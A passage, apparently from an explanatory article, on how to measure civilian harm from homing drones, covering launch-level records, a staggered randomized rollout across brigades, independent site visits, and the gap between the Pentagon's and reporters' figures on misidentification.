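The army could truthfully announce that harm per hit had fallen by three-quarters, even while a human rights group correctly reported that total harm to civilians had more than doubled. Misidentification would also have grown from a minor cause of harm into the main one, although the pilots were choosing targets no better or worse than before.

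To separate these effects, a military would have to record every launch, including drones that never arrived and attacks that pilots called off. For each launch, it would need to know whether homing was on, what the pilot designated, what the drone hit and whether civilians were hurt. It would also need to sort civilian casualties by whether the drone strayed, hit a correct target with bystanders nearby, hit a target the pilot had wrongly designated, or was deliberately used against civilians.

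Researchers would still have to estimate what the army would have done without homing. In the example, homing drones hurt 40 more civilians than the hand-flown ones. If the additional 2,000 launches replaced artillery fire that would have hurt 100, fewer civilians were hurt overall. An army that gave homing modules to some brigades a few months before others could compare the two groups over the same period, counting harm from all their weapons rather than just from drones. Choosing the first brigades by lot would keep the army from favoring its best units.

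Outsiders would also have to visit a random sample of the sites, since the Pentagon attributed 4 percent of cases to misidentification in its files, while reporters on the ground put the share at 17 percent. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. UN monitors can't get into occupied Ukraine to check, and many of the homing drones land there.
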